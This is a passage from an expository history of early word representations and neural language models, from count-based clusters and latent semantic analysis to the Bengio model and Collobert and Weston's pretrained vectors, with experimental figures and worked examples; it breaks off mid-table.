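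Koo and colleagues applied the clusters to dependency parsing, the task of finding which other word each word in a sentence depends on. In "the dog ate", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "ate". Some clusters reflect meaning rather than grammar, so it was unclear whether they would help with a grammatical task. They ran the same parser with and without cluster features, and excluded the labelled sentences from the text used for clustering. With clusters, the share of words attached correctly rose from 92.02 to 93.16 per cent in English and from 86.13 to 87.13 per cent in Czech. Adding clusters helped about as much as doubling the labelled data. The English parser scored 87.47 per cent when trained on 1,000 sentences with clusters, and 87.67 per cent when trained on 2,000 sentences without them.

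The prefixes that had worked for finding names worked badly for parsing, so Koo and colleagues had to use much shorter ones, of four to six digits, together with the full path. They suggest that finding names requires finer distinctions than parsing does, such as between "Alice" and "Intel". The same tree was useful for both tasks, but researchers had to choose the right level of detail for each.

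The short prefixes served as a substitute for parts of speech, and a further experiment showed how good a substitute they were. It used a simpler version of the English parser and a different set of test sentences:

| Features besides the words themselves | Words attached correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 77.19% |
| Clusters | 90.69% |
| Parts of speech | 90.89% |
| Both | 92.33% |

The part-of-speech tags came from a tagger trained on hand-labelled text, whereas the clusters came from unlabelled text alone. The clusters nearly made up for the tags when the parser lacked them, and they also helped when it had both.

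### Vectors from co-occurrence counts

Vectors can show that "coffee" is closer to "tea" than to "soup", whereas a class only records whether a word belongs to it. Furnas, Deerwester and colleagues (1988) introduced one way to compute word vectors in *Information Retrieval using a Singular Value Decomposition Model of Latent Semantic Structure*, and Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) described it more fully in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*. They wanted to find documents that are relevant to a query but use different words.

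Latent semantic analysis begins with a table $X$ that has a row for each word and a column for each document. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the document. A standard method from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, splits the table into three factors, and the program keeps only the $k$ largest components:

$$X\approx T_k\,S_k\,D_k^{\top}$$

No other table built from $k$ components is closer to the original in squared error. Each row of $T_kS_k$ is a vector of $k$ numbers for one word, and each row of $D_kS_k$ is a vector for one document. Deerwester and colleagues used about 100 components for thousands of words. So few numbers per word can't reproduce every count, but they preserve the main patterns, and words that occur in similar documents get similar vectors.

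They demonstrated the method on nine titles of technical reports, five about people using computers and four about graph theory. A search for titles containing words from the query "human computer interaction" missed two of the five relevant titles, including "The EPS user interface management system", which has no word in common with the query. Latent semantic analysis found all five and none of the graph theory titles. It could connect "human" and "user", which never occur in the same title, because both occur in titles with "interface", "computer" and "system".

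The results on larger collections were mixed. On 1,033 medical abstracts, average precision was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for matching words, but Deerwester and colleagues warn that the topics in this collection were probably unusually easy to separate. On 1,460 abstracts in information science, both methods scored 0.11. They also note that because each word has only one point, the vector for "bank" is an average of its meanings and may not be close to any of them.

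Lund and Burgess (1996), in *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence*, counted each word's neighbours instead of the documents it appeared in. Their method, HAL (hyperspace analogue to language), moves a window along the text and gives nearer words a higher score. With a window of five words, an adjacent word scores 5, the next one 4, and so on down to 1. In "the horse raced past the barn fell", the scores for the words before "barn" are 6 for "the", 4 for "past", 3 for "raced" and 2 for "horse". "The" scores 6 because it occurs twice, at distances one and five (5 + 1). A word's full vector combines its scores for the words before it with those for the words after it.

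Lund and Burgess applied this to 160 million words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, with a window of ten words. The nearest neighbours of "cardboard" were "plastic", "rubber", "glass", "thin" and "tiny". Those of "monopoly" were less apt: "threat", "huge", "moral", "gun" and "large". The vectors for "road" and "street" were very similar, although the two words rarely occur together. They share the words around them, so one can often replace the other in a sentence. Distances between vectors also correlated with how fast people recognised a word after seeing a related one, about as strongly as people's similarity ratings had in an earlier experiment.

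The choice of context affects which words count as similar, as Brown and colleagues also found with word classes. Counts of adjacent words gave them a class with "mother", "wife", "father" and "son", which can replace one another in many sentences. When they counted words up to 500 positions apart and left out the closest ones, they got a class with "attorney", "counsel", "trial", "court" and "judge", which share a topic. The first type of similarity should be more useful for finding names in text, and the second for document search.

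### Features from thousands of word-prediction problems

Ando and Zhang (2005) combined singular value decomposition with word prediction in *A High-Performance Semi-Supervised Learning Method for Text Chunking*. They turned 27 million words of unlabelled Reuters news into thousands of small problems, such as predicting whether a hidden word is "Smith" from the words around it. Other problems involved predicting the previous or next word. For each problem they trained a linear classifier, which adds up one weight for each feature of the context.

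Classifiers for similar words should have similar weights. "Smith" and "Jones" both often follow "Mr", for instance, so both classifiers would give "Mr" a high weight. Ando and Zhang put all the weights into one table and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns that the classifiers shared. They kept 50 patterns for each group of features, as the rows of a matrix $\Theta$. The name finder then computes the score for each label as

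$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+v^{\top}\Theta x$$

where $x$ holds the ordinary features of a word and its context, and $\Theta x$ holds the new features. Training on the labelled data sets $w$ and $v$ but leaves $\Theta$ unchanged, so $\Theta x$ is an early case of frozen features. Latent semantic analysis looks for patterns that reproduce the counts as closely as possible, whereas this method looks for patterns that are useful for prediction. One pattern gave high weights to "Ltd", "Inc" and "Plc", and another to first names such as "Peter" and "Charles".

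On the CoNLL 2003 test for named entity recognition, the new features raised F1 from 85.45 to 89.31, a score that the neural network of Collobert and colleagues did not beat in 2011. With 10,000 labelled words instead of 204,000, the features raised F1 by 10.1 points, to 78.42. Of the 3,288 problems, 288 involved predicting the output of a classifier trained on the labelled data rather than words. The word problems alone gave 88.54, still about 3 points above the system without them. As with Collobert and colleagues, the unlabelled text came from the same news agency as the test, which may have helped. In a preliminary experiment, Ando and Zhang also used word clusters as Miller and colleagues had, but found no improvement on their tasks.

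Ando and Zhang's classifiers do not form a language model, although Ando and Zhang compare their problems to language modelling. Each classifier makes a yes-or-no prediction about one word, often using the text on both sides, and together they assign no probability to a sentence. Latent semantic analysis and HAL do not predict words. Brown and colleagues' classes do come from a language model, since the program chooses them to make each word as probable as possible given the previous word. Spatter used such classes in 1995, and Miller and colleagues measured their benefit in 2004, four years before Collobert and Weston first shared a neural network's word vectors across tasks. The first transferable features from a language model therefore came from counts rather than from a neural network.

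## The first neural language models

Latent semantic analysis computes word vectors from a finished table of counts. A neural network can instead learn the vectors while it learns to predict, so they encode information that helps with prediction. Researchers showed this in the 1980s with networks that handled a few dozen symbols. By 2003 the method worked on millions of words of real text, but it required a great deal of computing time.

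### Learned vectors in small networks

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees contain 104 three-part facts, such as "Victoria, husband, James". The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to produce the second person. Each person had a separate input unit, as in a one-hot vector, so the input contained no information about which people were similar. But the 24 inputs for people all fed into just six units, which forced the network to represent each person with six numbers. Hinton trained it by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly.

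After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one of the six units separated the English people from the Italians. Another recorded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family. None of the facts mentions these properties. No unit recorded the person's sex, probably because the task didn't require it, since "aunt" or "husband" already determines the sex of the answer.

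Hinton tested the network on the four remaining facts in two runs from different random starts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Four facts are too few to measure how well the network generalises, but simple correlations would have counted against the right answers, since the first person in each test fact had never appeared with that answer during training.

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word. For each word, the hidden layer, which lies between input and output, received the word and a copy of its own values from the previous step. Those values depended on the step before, so information could pass from much earlier words, whereas an n-gram model is limited to a fixed window.

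Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. The program filled in templates, one of which was a human, a verb of eating and a food. Elman joined the sentences into a stream of 27,534 words, with no breaks between sentences, and trained the network, which had 150 hidden units, on six passes through the stream.

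Even a perfect model could not always name the next word, because several words may fit. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed the same beginning of a sentence. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions. The outputs did not have to add up to one, so they were scores rather than probabilities.

To see what the hidden layer had learned, Elman averaged its values over all occurrences of each word and grouped the words whose averages were similar. The nouns separated from the verbs. The verbs divided by whether they take an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with further groups for humans, large animals, small animals, foods and breakable things. Nobody had given the network these labels, but Elman's program had used much the same classes to build the sentences, so the text reflected them much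 more sharply than ordinary English does.

Tony Plate pointed out that averaging could produce such groups without any learning. The hidden layer retains some information about the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words, so their averages would be similar even in an untrained network. Elman responded by grouping all the individual occurrences, and found that none of them were grouped with the occurrences of a different word. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would have tested Plate's point more directly.

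The second analysis also showed that the hidden values for a single word differed between its occurrences. Those for "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly formed one group and those for "boy" at the end another, which makes them an early example of contextual representations. Elman also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", in new sentences and ran them through the network without more training. "Zog" took the place that "man" had occupied among the nouns. The network could only have placed it there from the surrounding words, but this test also used averages, so Plate's objection applies to it too.

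In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had already trained Elman's type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that it could learn to recognise the grammar perfectly.

### A neural model of real text

Researchers had tried neural language models on real text before Bengio and colleagues published theirs in 2000, with a longer version in 2003. Wei Xu and Alexander Rudnicky independently proposed one in 2000, but it had no hidden units and took only the previous word as input, so it could learn little beyond unigram and bigram statistics.

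The Bengio model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it, like an n-gram model. It first looks up a vector of $m$ numbers for each of those words in a table, $C$, which has one row for every word in the vocabulary. All positions share the same table, so anything the network learns about "dog" as the previous word also applies when "dog" is four words back. The network then joins the vectors end to end:

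$$x=(C(w_{t-1}),\,C(w_{t-2}),\dots,C(w_{t-n+1}))$$

From $x$ it computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$y=b+Wx+U\tanh(d+Hx)$$

The expression $d+Hx$ gives one number for each of the $h$ hidden units, and the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Without this bend the network could only add up separate contributions from each context word. With it, the network can also respond to combinations of words. $U$ turns the hidden values into scores, $W$ is an optional direct link from the word vectors to the scores, and $b$ gives every word a starting score. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one:

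$$P(w_t\mid w_{t-n+1},\dots,w_{t-1})=\frac{e^{y_{w_t}}}{\sum_{i}e^{y_i}}$$

After each word of the training text, the program slightly adjusts all the weights, including the rows of $C$ for the context words, to raise the log probability of the word that occurred. The vectors need no separate training because they are the first layer of the predictor.

The network for Associated Press news had a vocabulary of 17,964 words, vectors of 100 numbers and 60 hidden units, and it used five words of context ($n=6$, counting the predicted word). Its weights add up as follows:

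| Part | Size | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, $C$ | 17,964 × 100 | 1,796,400 |
| Direct links, $W$ | 17,964 × 500 | 8,982,000 |
| Hidden layer to scores, $U$ | 17,964 × 60 | 1,077,840 |
| Word vectors to hidden layer, $H$ | 60 × 500 | 30,000 |
| Starting values, $b$ and $d$ | 17,964 + 60 | 18,024 |
| Total | | 11,904,264 |

The word vectors make up 15 per cent of the total. Another word of context would add about 1.8 million weights but would multiply the number of possible n-grams by 17,964.

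### How one sentence raises the probability of others

Six of the seven words in "The cat is walking in the bedroom" have a counterpart in "A dog was running in a room", and swapping these pairs in every combination gives 64 sentences. Bengio and colleagues expect training on any one of these sentences to raise the probability of the others, because similar words have similar vectors.

The direct links make this easy to calculate. Suppose the network trains on "cat is walking" with two words of context, had given "walking" a probability of $p$, and changes its weights in steps of size $\varepsilon$. The update adds $\varepsilon(1-p)$ to the starting score of "walking" and $\varepsilon(1-p)\,x$ to its row of $W$. In a different context $x'$, these changes raise the score of "walking" by

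$$\varepsilon(1-p)\,(1+x\cdot x')$$

The dot product $x\cdot x'$ compares the two contexts position by position, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Take the invented vectors (0.9, 0.1) for "cat", (0.8, 0.2) for "dog", (−0.7, 0.6) for "piano" and (0.2, −0.5) for "is". The score of "walking" then rises by these multiples of $\varepsilon(1-p)$:

| Context | With one-hot vectors | With the invented vectors |
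|---|---|---|
| cat is | 3 | 2.11 |
| dog is | 2 | 2.03 |
| piano is | 2 | 0.72 |

With one-hot vectors, "dog is" gains no more than "piano is", much as in a back-off model, but with the invented vectors it gains almost as much as the context the network was trained on.

The word vectors start out random. Whenever "cat" comes before "slept" in the training text, the update moves the vector of "cat" in a direction that raises the score of "slept". If "dog" also comes before "slept", its vector moves in much the same direction. As a result, words that help to predict the same words end up with similar vectors.

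The argument is weaker for the word being predicted. Each word has its own rows in $W$ and $U$, unconnected to its vector in $C$, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes no use of similarities between predicted words. Training on the cat sentence directly raises the probability of "bedroom" after "A dog was running in a". It can raise the probability of "room" only indirectly, through changes to the word vectors and the hidden layer, while the softmax directly lowers it a little because the probabilities have to add up to one. Bengio and colleagues proposed a variant that would also take the predicted word's vector from $C$.

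### What the experiments found

On the Brown corpus, the test perplexities were:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Trigram with Jelinek-Mercer smoothing | 336 |
| 5-gram with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing | 321 |
| Best n-gram model, a trigram with 500 word classes | 312 |
| Network alone, best on the validation text | 276 |
| Network alone, lowest test perplexity | 268 |
| Best network, averaged with the Jelinek-Mercer trigram | 252 |

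The paper describes the result as a difference of about 24 per cent, because the n-gram model's perplexity of 312 is that much higher than the neural model's 252. Relative to the n-gram model, perplexity fell by 19 per cent.

Some of that gain came from the averaging. A fairer comparison uses the network alone, chosen by its score on the validation text, which Bengio and colleagues had set aside for this purpose. Choosing the network that scored 268 would mean using the test text to select the model. The network that did best on the validation text scored 276 on the test text, about 12 per cent below the best n-gram model. The network and the trigram must have made different mistakes, because a simple average of two models that made the same mistakes would gain nothing.

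The network also made better use of context than the class-based model. Increasing the context from two words to four, with all else equal, lowered the network's perplexity from 293 to 279, while the class-based model's stayed at 312. Hidden units also helped. The full network had a perplexity of 268, compared with 310 for a version without them.

On the much larger AP News corpus, the network, again mixed with a trigram, reached a perplexity of 109, about 7 per cent lower than the best n-gram model's 117. Training took three weeks on 40 processors, enough for only five passes through the text, and the network showed no sign of overfitting when it stopped. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for the network alone, so it is unclear whether it would have beaten the n-gram model by itself.

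For the 2000 version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues also tried ready-made word vectors. They counted how often each word occurred in each of about 9,000 common contexts, then used singular value decomposition to compress the counts to 30 numbers per word. A network that kept these vectors fixed had a perplexity of 345.8 on the Brown corpus, hardly better than the trigram's 348. The same network reached 265 when training also adjusted the vectors. Starting from the count-based vectors instead of random ones saved about two passes through the text but improved the final perplexity by less than 0.3 per cent.

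In later terminology, this compared frozen features with fine-tuning, and the frozen features performed much worse. The result shows that these particular vectors lacked information needed to predict the next word, though they might still have been useful for tagging words or finding names.

Bengio and colleagues also did not try their learned vectors on another task. They measured only perplexity, and in 2003 they listed "interpreting (and possibly using)" the vectors among their ideas for future work. Their results are therefore evidence that learned vectors improve next-word prediction, but not that the vectors transfer to other tasks. Like Deerwester and colleagues, they also saw that a single vector poorly represents a word with several meanings.

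### The cost of the output layer

An n-gram model can look up the probability of one word without computing the others, because its builders normalise the table in advance. Softmax adds up the exponentials of all the scores, so the network must score every word in the vocabulary even to get one probability. In the AP News network, each score takes about 561 operations: 500 for the direct links, 60 for the hidden units and one for the starting score. For 17,964 words this comes to about 10.1 million operations, compared with about 31,000 for everything before the scores. The output layer therefore accounts for 99.7 per cent of the operations, and the network repeats them for every word of the training text.

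One remedy is to use the network only for the likely words. The 2000 paper describes a version in which a trigram model supplies a short list of candidates for each context. The network divides probability among the words on the list, and the trigram model assigns probabilities to the rest.

A second remedy replaces the sum with a sample. The gradient, which tells the program how to change the weights, has two parts:

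$$\nabla\log P(w)=\nabla y_w-\sum_i P(i)\,\nabla y_i$$

The first part of the gradient raises the score of the word that occurred. The second part lowers the score of every word in proportion to its probability, which takes a lot of computation because it covers the whole vocabulary. This part is an average, so the program can estimate it from a few words. Importance sampling draws these words from a simple model $Q$, such as a table of word frequencies. It weights each sampled word by $e^{y_i}/Q(i)$, where $y_i$ is the word's score, to correct for the difference between $Q$ and the network. It then divides by the total of the weights, so the program never computes the full softmax sum.

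*Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling* (Bengio and Senecal, 2003) made training on the Brown corpus 19 times faster in this way. But as the network improved, its predictions moved away from simple word frequencies, and the method needed more and more samples. *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Senécal and Bengio, 2003) solved this by continually adjusting a bigram model to follow the network's predictions. On a single processor, 26 hours of training gave the same test perplexity as 113 days with the full sum, a speed-up of about 100. Sampling helps only during training, because getting an exact probability from the finished network still requires computing every score.

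Morin and Bengio (2005), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model*, changed the output layer by arranging the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree, much like the tree produced by merging Brown classes. They built the tree largely from WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of how words are related. At each fork, the network gives a probability of turning left, and a word's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. The probabilities of all the words automatically add up to one. With a balanced tree for 17,964 words, computing a word's probability takes about 14 decisions instead of 17,964 scores. According to Mnih and Hinton, in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, the tree made the model more than 100 times faster but considerably worse at prediction.

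Mnih and Hinton built their trees automatically and combined them with a simpler network, the log-bilinear model. This model has no tanh layer. It multiplies the vector $r$ of each context word by a matrix $M_i$ for that word's position, and adds up the results to predict the vector of the next word. Words whose own vectors match the prediction get high probabilities:

$$\hat r=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}M_i\,r_{w_i}\qquad\qquad P(w)=\frac{e^{\hat r\cdot r_w+b_w}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r\cdot r_j+b_j}}$$

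The network uses the same vectors for context words and predicted words, so "room" and "bedroom" get similar scores if their vectors are similar. This removes the weakness in the Bengio design. In the tree version, the network compares $\hat r$ with a vector for each fork.

To build a tree, Mnih and Hinton first trained a model on a random one. They described each word by the average of the vectors that the model predicted in the places where the word occurred, and then split the words repeatedly into two similar groups. In this way one network's representations helped to construct another, though both had the same task. Results on AP News show how much the tree matters:

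| Model | Perplexity | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Log-bilinear, full softmax | 117.0 | 6,420 |
| Random tree | 151.2 | 4 |
| Balanced tree from learned vectors | 131.3 | 4 |
| Four trees combined, with words in several places | 112.1 | 32 |
| 5-gram, Kneser-Ney | 123.2 | – |

The combined trees did better than the full softmax and took one two-hundredth of the time. The method put rare words that were hard to group in the most places, rather than words with several meanings. These figures can't be compared with those of Bengio and colleagues, even though both papers used the same corpus, because the 5-gram baseline was 117 in one and 123.2 in the other.

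### Speech recognition and recurrent networks

Bengio and colleagues cite Holger Schwenk and Jean-Luc Gauvain, who in 2002 used a neural language model to reduce the number of words a speech recogniser got wrong. Schwenk and Gauvain also saved time by restricting the network to likely words, which suits speech recognition because the recogniser only needs to compare the few words that sound alike.

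All of these models except Elman's use a fixed number of previous words. Bengio and colleagues suggested using recurrent networks to overcome this limit, and in 2010 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues built recurrent language models for speech recognition. Recurrent networks then became the leading type of language model until transformers replaced them.

### How much was design and how much was hardware

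Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, rebuilt the Bengio model with modern equipment and methods. They trained every version on the same collection of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103, so differences in data play no part:

| Model | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, close to the original size | 32 million | 216.0 |
| Original design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 |
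| 16 layers, longer window, modern training methods | 146 million | 41.9 |
| The same, with a summary of more distant words | 148 million | 31.7 |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 |

Enlarging the original model closes about a quarter of the gap in log loss between it and the transformer. The extra layers, longer window and modern training methods close about half of the gap. The last quarter is the difference between a network with a short window and one that can use distant words, and adding a crude summary of those words closes more than half of this difference. The exact shares depend on the order of the improvements.

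The 16-layer model depended on newer methods as well as faster hardware. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that deep networks are easier to train, came more than a decade after the Bengio model. When Sun and Iyyer removed them from the 16-layer model, its perplexity rose to 660, far worse than the small original. Replacing the modern optimiser Adam with the plain gradient descent that Bengio and colleagues had used gave a perplexity of 418.5. But the newer methods would have been of limited use in 2003, because the 16-layer model took about 32 hours to train on four graphics processors.

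The rebuilt model predicted better than a transformer of the same size when given fewer than 20 tokens of context, but the transformer did better with longer contexts. Sun and Iyyer also tested both on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is predictable only from distant text. The rebuilt model got 0.4 per cent of these words right and the transformer 30.6 per cent. On comparison passages without this requirement, the rebuilt model got 30.5 per cent right and the transformer 35.8 per cent.

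## Collobert and Weston: word vectors shared across tasks

Bengio and colleagues used their word vectors only to predict the next word. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, then at NEC Laboratories in Princeton, tried similar vectors on other language tasks. Most systems for those tasks relied on features that researchers had designed by hand. Many also took another program's output as input, so a tagger's mistakes could cause further mistakes in a parser. In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2008), Collobert and Weston instead trained a neural network for each task, with all the networks sharing one table of word vectors.

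### One table, several networks

The table has a vector for each of the 30,000 most common words in Wikipedia and a single vector shared by all other words. To tag a word's part of speech, a network takes the vectors of that word and the two words on each side. The networks for chunking and for finding names work the same way.

Semantic role labelling needs a different design, because a phrase's role depends on a verb that may be far away. The network for this task computes 100 features for every three consecutive words and keeps only each feature's highest value across the sentence. Each word also has two small vectors that encode its distance from the verb and from the word being labelled.

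Training alternates between the tasks. At each step, the program picks a task, draws a random example from that task's data, and adjusts both that task's network and the shared vectors. If a chunking example changes the vector for "dog", the role labeller uses the changed vector the next time "dog" comes up. This is called multitask training. The tasks can use different texts, so nobody has to label the same sentences for all of them.

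### A language model that does not predict the next word

One of the tasks needed no labels. Collobert and Weston called it a language model, but it did not predict the next word or produce probabilities. Its network takes a window of eleven words from Wikipedia and gives it a single score. Training pushes the score of the real window $s$ above the score of $s^w$, the same window with its middle word replaced by a random word $w$. The loss for such a pair is

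$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-f(s)+f(s^w)\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the network's score. The loss is zero once the real window wins by at least one point. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) recommends this kind of ranking loss when all the available examples are correct and the program has to make wrong ones by corrupting them.

Suppose, to simplify, that each window has three words, each word has a single number, and a window's score is the sum of its words' numbers. Let "black" be 0.2, "coffee" 0.1, "cooled" 0.2 and "piano" −0.4. Then "black coffee cooled" scores 0.5, "black piano cooled" scores 0, and the loss is 0.5. An update with a step size of 0.1 raises "coffee" to 0.2 and lowers "piano" to −0.5. The scores become 0.6 and −0.1, and the loss falls to 0.3. After two more updates the loss is zero, and this pair causes no further changes.

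If the score were a plain sum, the vectors for "black" and "cooled" wouldn't move, because the real window would push them up exactly as much as the corrupted one pushed them down. The sum would also rank "coffee" above "piano" in every context, even between "the" and "played". Collobert and Weston's network avoids both problems with a layer of 100 hidden units between the vectors and the score. These units respond to combinations of words, so the score of the middle word depends on its neighbours, and the two pushes on a neighbour generally don't cancel.

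The ranking loss also avoids the heavy computation in the Bengio model's output layer. With 50-number vectors, scoring a window takes about 55,000 multiplications, and each update scores two windows. A softmax over 30,000 words would take three million multiplications in the output layer alone.

Collobert and Weston first trained the language model by itself, which took about a week on one computer, and then used its vectors as the starting point for joint training. In an interview published by Facebook (2018), they recalled that it had taken six months to make the language model work, and that the published one came from a two-month run they had almost forgotten.

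### Which tasks helped role labelling

Collobert and Weston concentrated on semantic role labelling, which they considered the hardest of the tasks. They measured the percentage of words with a wrong label, for three sizes of word vector:

| Tasks trained together | 15 numbers | 50 numbers | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role labelling alone | 16.54 | 17.33 | 18.40 |
| With part-of-speech tagging | 15.99 | 16.57 | 16.53 |
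| With chunking | 16.42 | 16.39 | 16.48 |
| With named entities | 16.67 | 17.29 | 17.21 |
| With all three labelled tasks | 16.33 | 16.36 | 16.27 |
| With WordNet synonyms | 15.46 | 15.17 | 15.17 |
| With the language model | 14.42 | 14.30 | 14.46 |
| With the language model and all three labelled tasks | 14.63 | 14.44 | 14.50 |

The language model helped most, and adding the labelled tasks to it gave no further gain. With 50 numbers per word, it lowered the role-labelling error by 3 points, from 17.33 to 14.30 per cent. Part of that gain comes from a weak baseline, since role labelling trained alone got worse as the vectors grew, probably because of overfitting. Compared with the best result for role labelling alone, 16.54 per cent, the gain is 2.2 points.

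The WordNet task trained the network to predict whether two words were related, with WordNet's hand-made entries as the correct answers. With 50 numbers per word, this gave about 70 per cent of the language model's gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from information about which words are alike, whatever its source. The language model has the advantage of covering words that WordNet lacks, such as "Dreamcast", a games console.

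The experiment can't separate pretraining from joint training, because the runs with the language model also started from its pretrained vectors.

### Counting words or counting phrases

Collobert and Weston described their result as state of the art, comparing their 14.30 per cent error with 16.54 per cent for ASSERT, a system that relies on parse trees. The ASSERT figure comes from tests in their 2007 paper, *Fast Semantic Extraction Using a Novel Neural Network Architecture*. They found that ASSERT overlooked many verbs, such as some uses of "is", and in those cases they counted every word as unlabelled. On the verbs that ASSERT did find, its error was 13.94 per cent. Their 2007 network's error was also 0.45 points lower on those verbs than overall. If the 2008 network had improved by as much, the two systems would have been about level.

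The measure was a bigger problem. Other researchers used F1, which counts whole phrases. In role labelling, a phrase must also have the right role, and the verb is excluded because it is too easy to find (Carreras and Màrquez, 2005, *Introduction to the CoNLL-2005 Shared Task*).

The sentence "The company bought sugar on the world market to meet export commitments" has four phrases besides the verb: the buyer, the thing bought, the place and the purpose. If a system leaves only "commitments" out of the purpose phrase, it gets one word in 12 wrong, an error of 8.3 per cent, but its F1 is 75 because only three of the four phrases are right.

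The 2011 paper by Collobert and colleagues reported F1, the standard measure. A network trained one word at a time, as in 2008, scored only 58.34 even with their best pretrained vectors, compared with 77.92 for the benchmark system. The 2008 network differed in size and vocabulary, so its own F1 is unknown, but the 2008 paper's claim to be state of the art looks doubtful on this measure.

Much of the shortfall came from choosing each word's label separately. Collobert and colleagues added a score for each pair of neighbouring labels and trained the network to score the correct label sequence for the whole sentence above other sequences. This raised F1 from 55.40 to 70.99 without any pretraining, a gain about five times as large as the one pretraining later added. In the Facebook interview, Collobert and Weston recalled that several researchers had argued with them after their 2007 talk, and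 said their choice of metric was "our fault".

### Pretraining first, then the task

In 2011, Collobert and colleagues separated the two stages. They trained a language model with the same ranking loss, copied its word vectors into a new network for each task, and adjusted them by training on the labelled data. They trained the language model for four weeks on 631 million words of Wikipedia, starting with the 5,000 most common words and enlarging the vocabulary in steps to 100,000. They then added Reuters news, bringing the total to 852 million words, and trained for another three weeks with a vocabulary of 130,000.

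| | Part-of-speech accuracy | Chunking F1 | Named entity F1 | Role labelling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 96.37 | 90.33 | 81.47 | 70.99 |
| Vectors from Wikipedia | 97.10 | 93.65 | 87.58 | 73.84 |
| Vectors from Wikipedia and Reuters | 97.20 | 93.63 | 88.67 | 74.15 |
| Earlier benchmark system | 97.24 | 94.29 | 89.31 | 77.92 |

Pretraining helped on all four tasks. Pretraining on the larger text closed only 46 per cent of the gap to the benchmark on role labelling, but more than 80 per cent on the other three tasks. The role-labelling benchmark used six parse trees per sentence, whereas the network used none. Giving the network one parse tree per sentence raised its F1 to 76.06.

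Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010) point out in *Word representations* that the Reuters corpus contains the articles used in the named-entity test. The second round of pretraining therefore included the test sentences, though not their labels.

Joint training on the labelled tasks added little or nothing to the gains from pretraining. In the networks that used a five-word window, chunking F1 rose from 93.63 to 94.10, but the jointly trained network also had a larger hidden layer, with 500 units instead of 300. Named entity F1 went from 88.67 to 88.62. In the networks that took in the whole sentence, named entity F1 fell from 88.78 to 88.27, while role labelling F1 rose from 74.15 to 74.29. Most of these differences could be chance, since scores varied by half a point when Collobert and colleagues trained a similar named entity network from ten random starts.

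The nearest neighbours of a word show how pretraining changed the vectors:

| Word | Nearest words after role-labelling training only | Nearest words after pretraining on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| France | persuade, Faw, Blackstock | Austria, Belgium, Germany |
| Xbox | decadent, Divo, Verus | Amiga, PlayStation, MSX |
| reddish | widescreen, Antica, shabby | greenish, bluish, pinkish |
| scratched | odd, Anchieta, emigration | nailed, smashed, punched |

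The table of vectors has five million numbers, but the labelled text for role labelling has only about 950,000 words. The most common 15 per cent of words make up about 90 per cent of that text, so if training uses only this text, most vectors get few updates and stay close to their random starting values. Wikipedia provides hundreds of times as much text. The words with vectors closest to that of "scratched" also share its grammatical form, which is useful for tagging.

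### Why they avoided probabilities

Collobert and Weston gave two reasons in 2008 for not training their model to predict probabilities. They wanted good word vectors rather than a good predictor, so they were free to use the words on both sides of the target word. They also wanted to avoid the computation the softmax requires. They suggested that earlier neural models might have failed to produce good word vectors because they used only the previous words. But those vectors had not been tested on other tasks, so there was little evidence that they were bad.

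The 2011 paper also argues that frequent phrases largely determine the average log loss, although rare but correct phrases are just as important for learning syntax. Collobert and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.25 bits per character for people predicting English, and 1.46 for a model based on letter counts. The difference of only about 0.2 bits would have to include everything people know about grammar and the world that the counts miss. A network could therefore learn a good deal of grammar with hardly any change in its log loss.

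The ranking loss only partly keeps frequent phrases from dominating training. They still appear in more training windows, but they stop affecting the network once it scores them at least one point above their corrupted versions. With log loss, even a perfect model still incurs a loss on words that nobody could predict.

Later work returned to modelling probabilities. *Curriculum learning for language modeling* (2021) describes pretraining as modelling the probability of each token given the ones before it. *Scaling LLM Pre-training with Vocabulary Curriculum* (2025) enlarges a model's vocabulary in stages, from 92 characters to 18,276 tokens, much as Collobert and colleagues enlarged their dictionary. But it measures progress in bits per character, the kind of measure Collobert's group had considered too insensitive.

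### The challenge from counts

Turian and colleagues tested whether a neural network was the best way to get useful word features by adding several kinds to existing systems for chunking and named entity recognition. They compared Brown clusters, vectors trained with a version of Collobert and Weston's ranking loss, and vectors from Mnih and Hinton's log-bilinear model. All three came from the same 37 million words of Reuters news. The table gives F1 on the test sets. The last column is for MUC7, a named entity test from outside the Reuters corpus.

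| Added features | Chunking | Named entities, Reuters | Named entities, MUC7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79 | 84.39 | 67.48 |
| Log-bilinear vectors | 94.00 | 88.13 | 75.25 |
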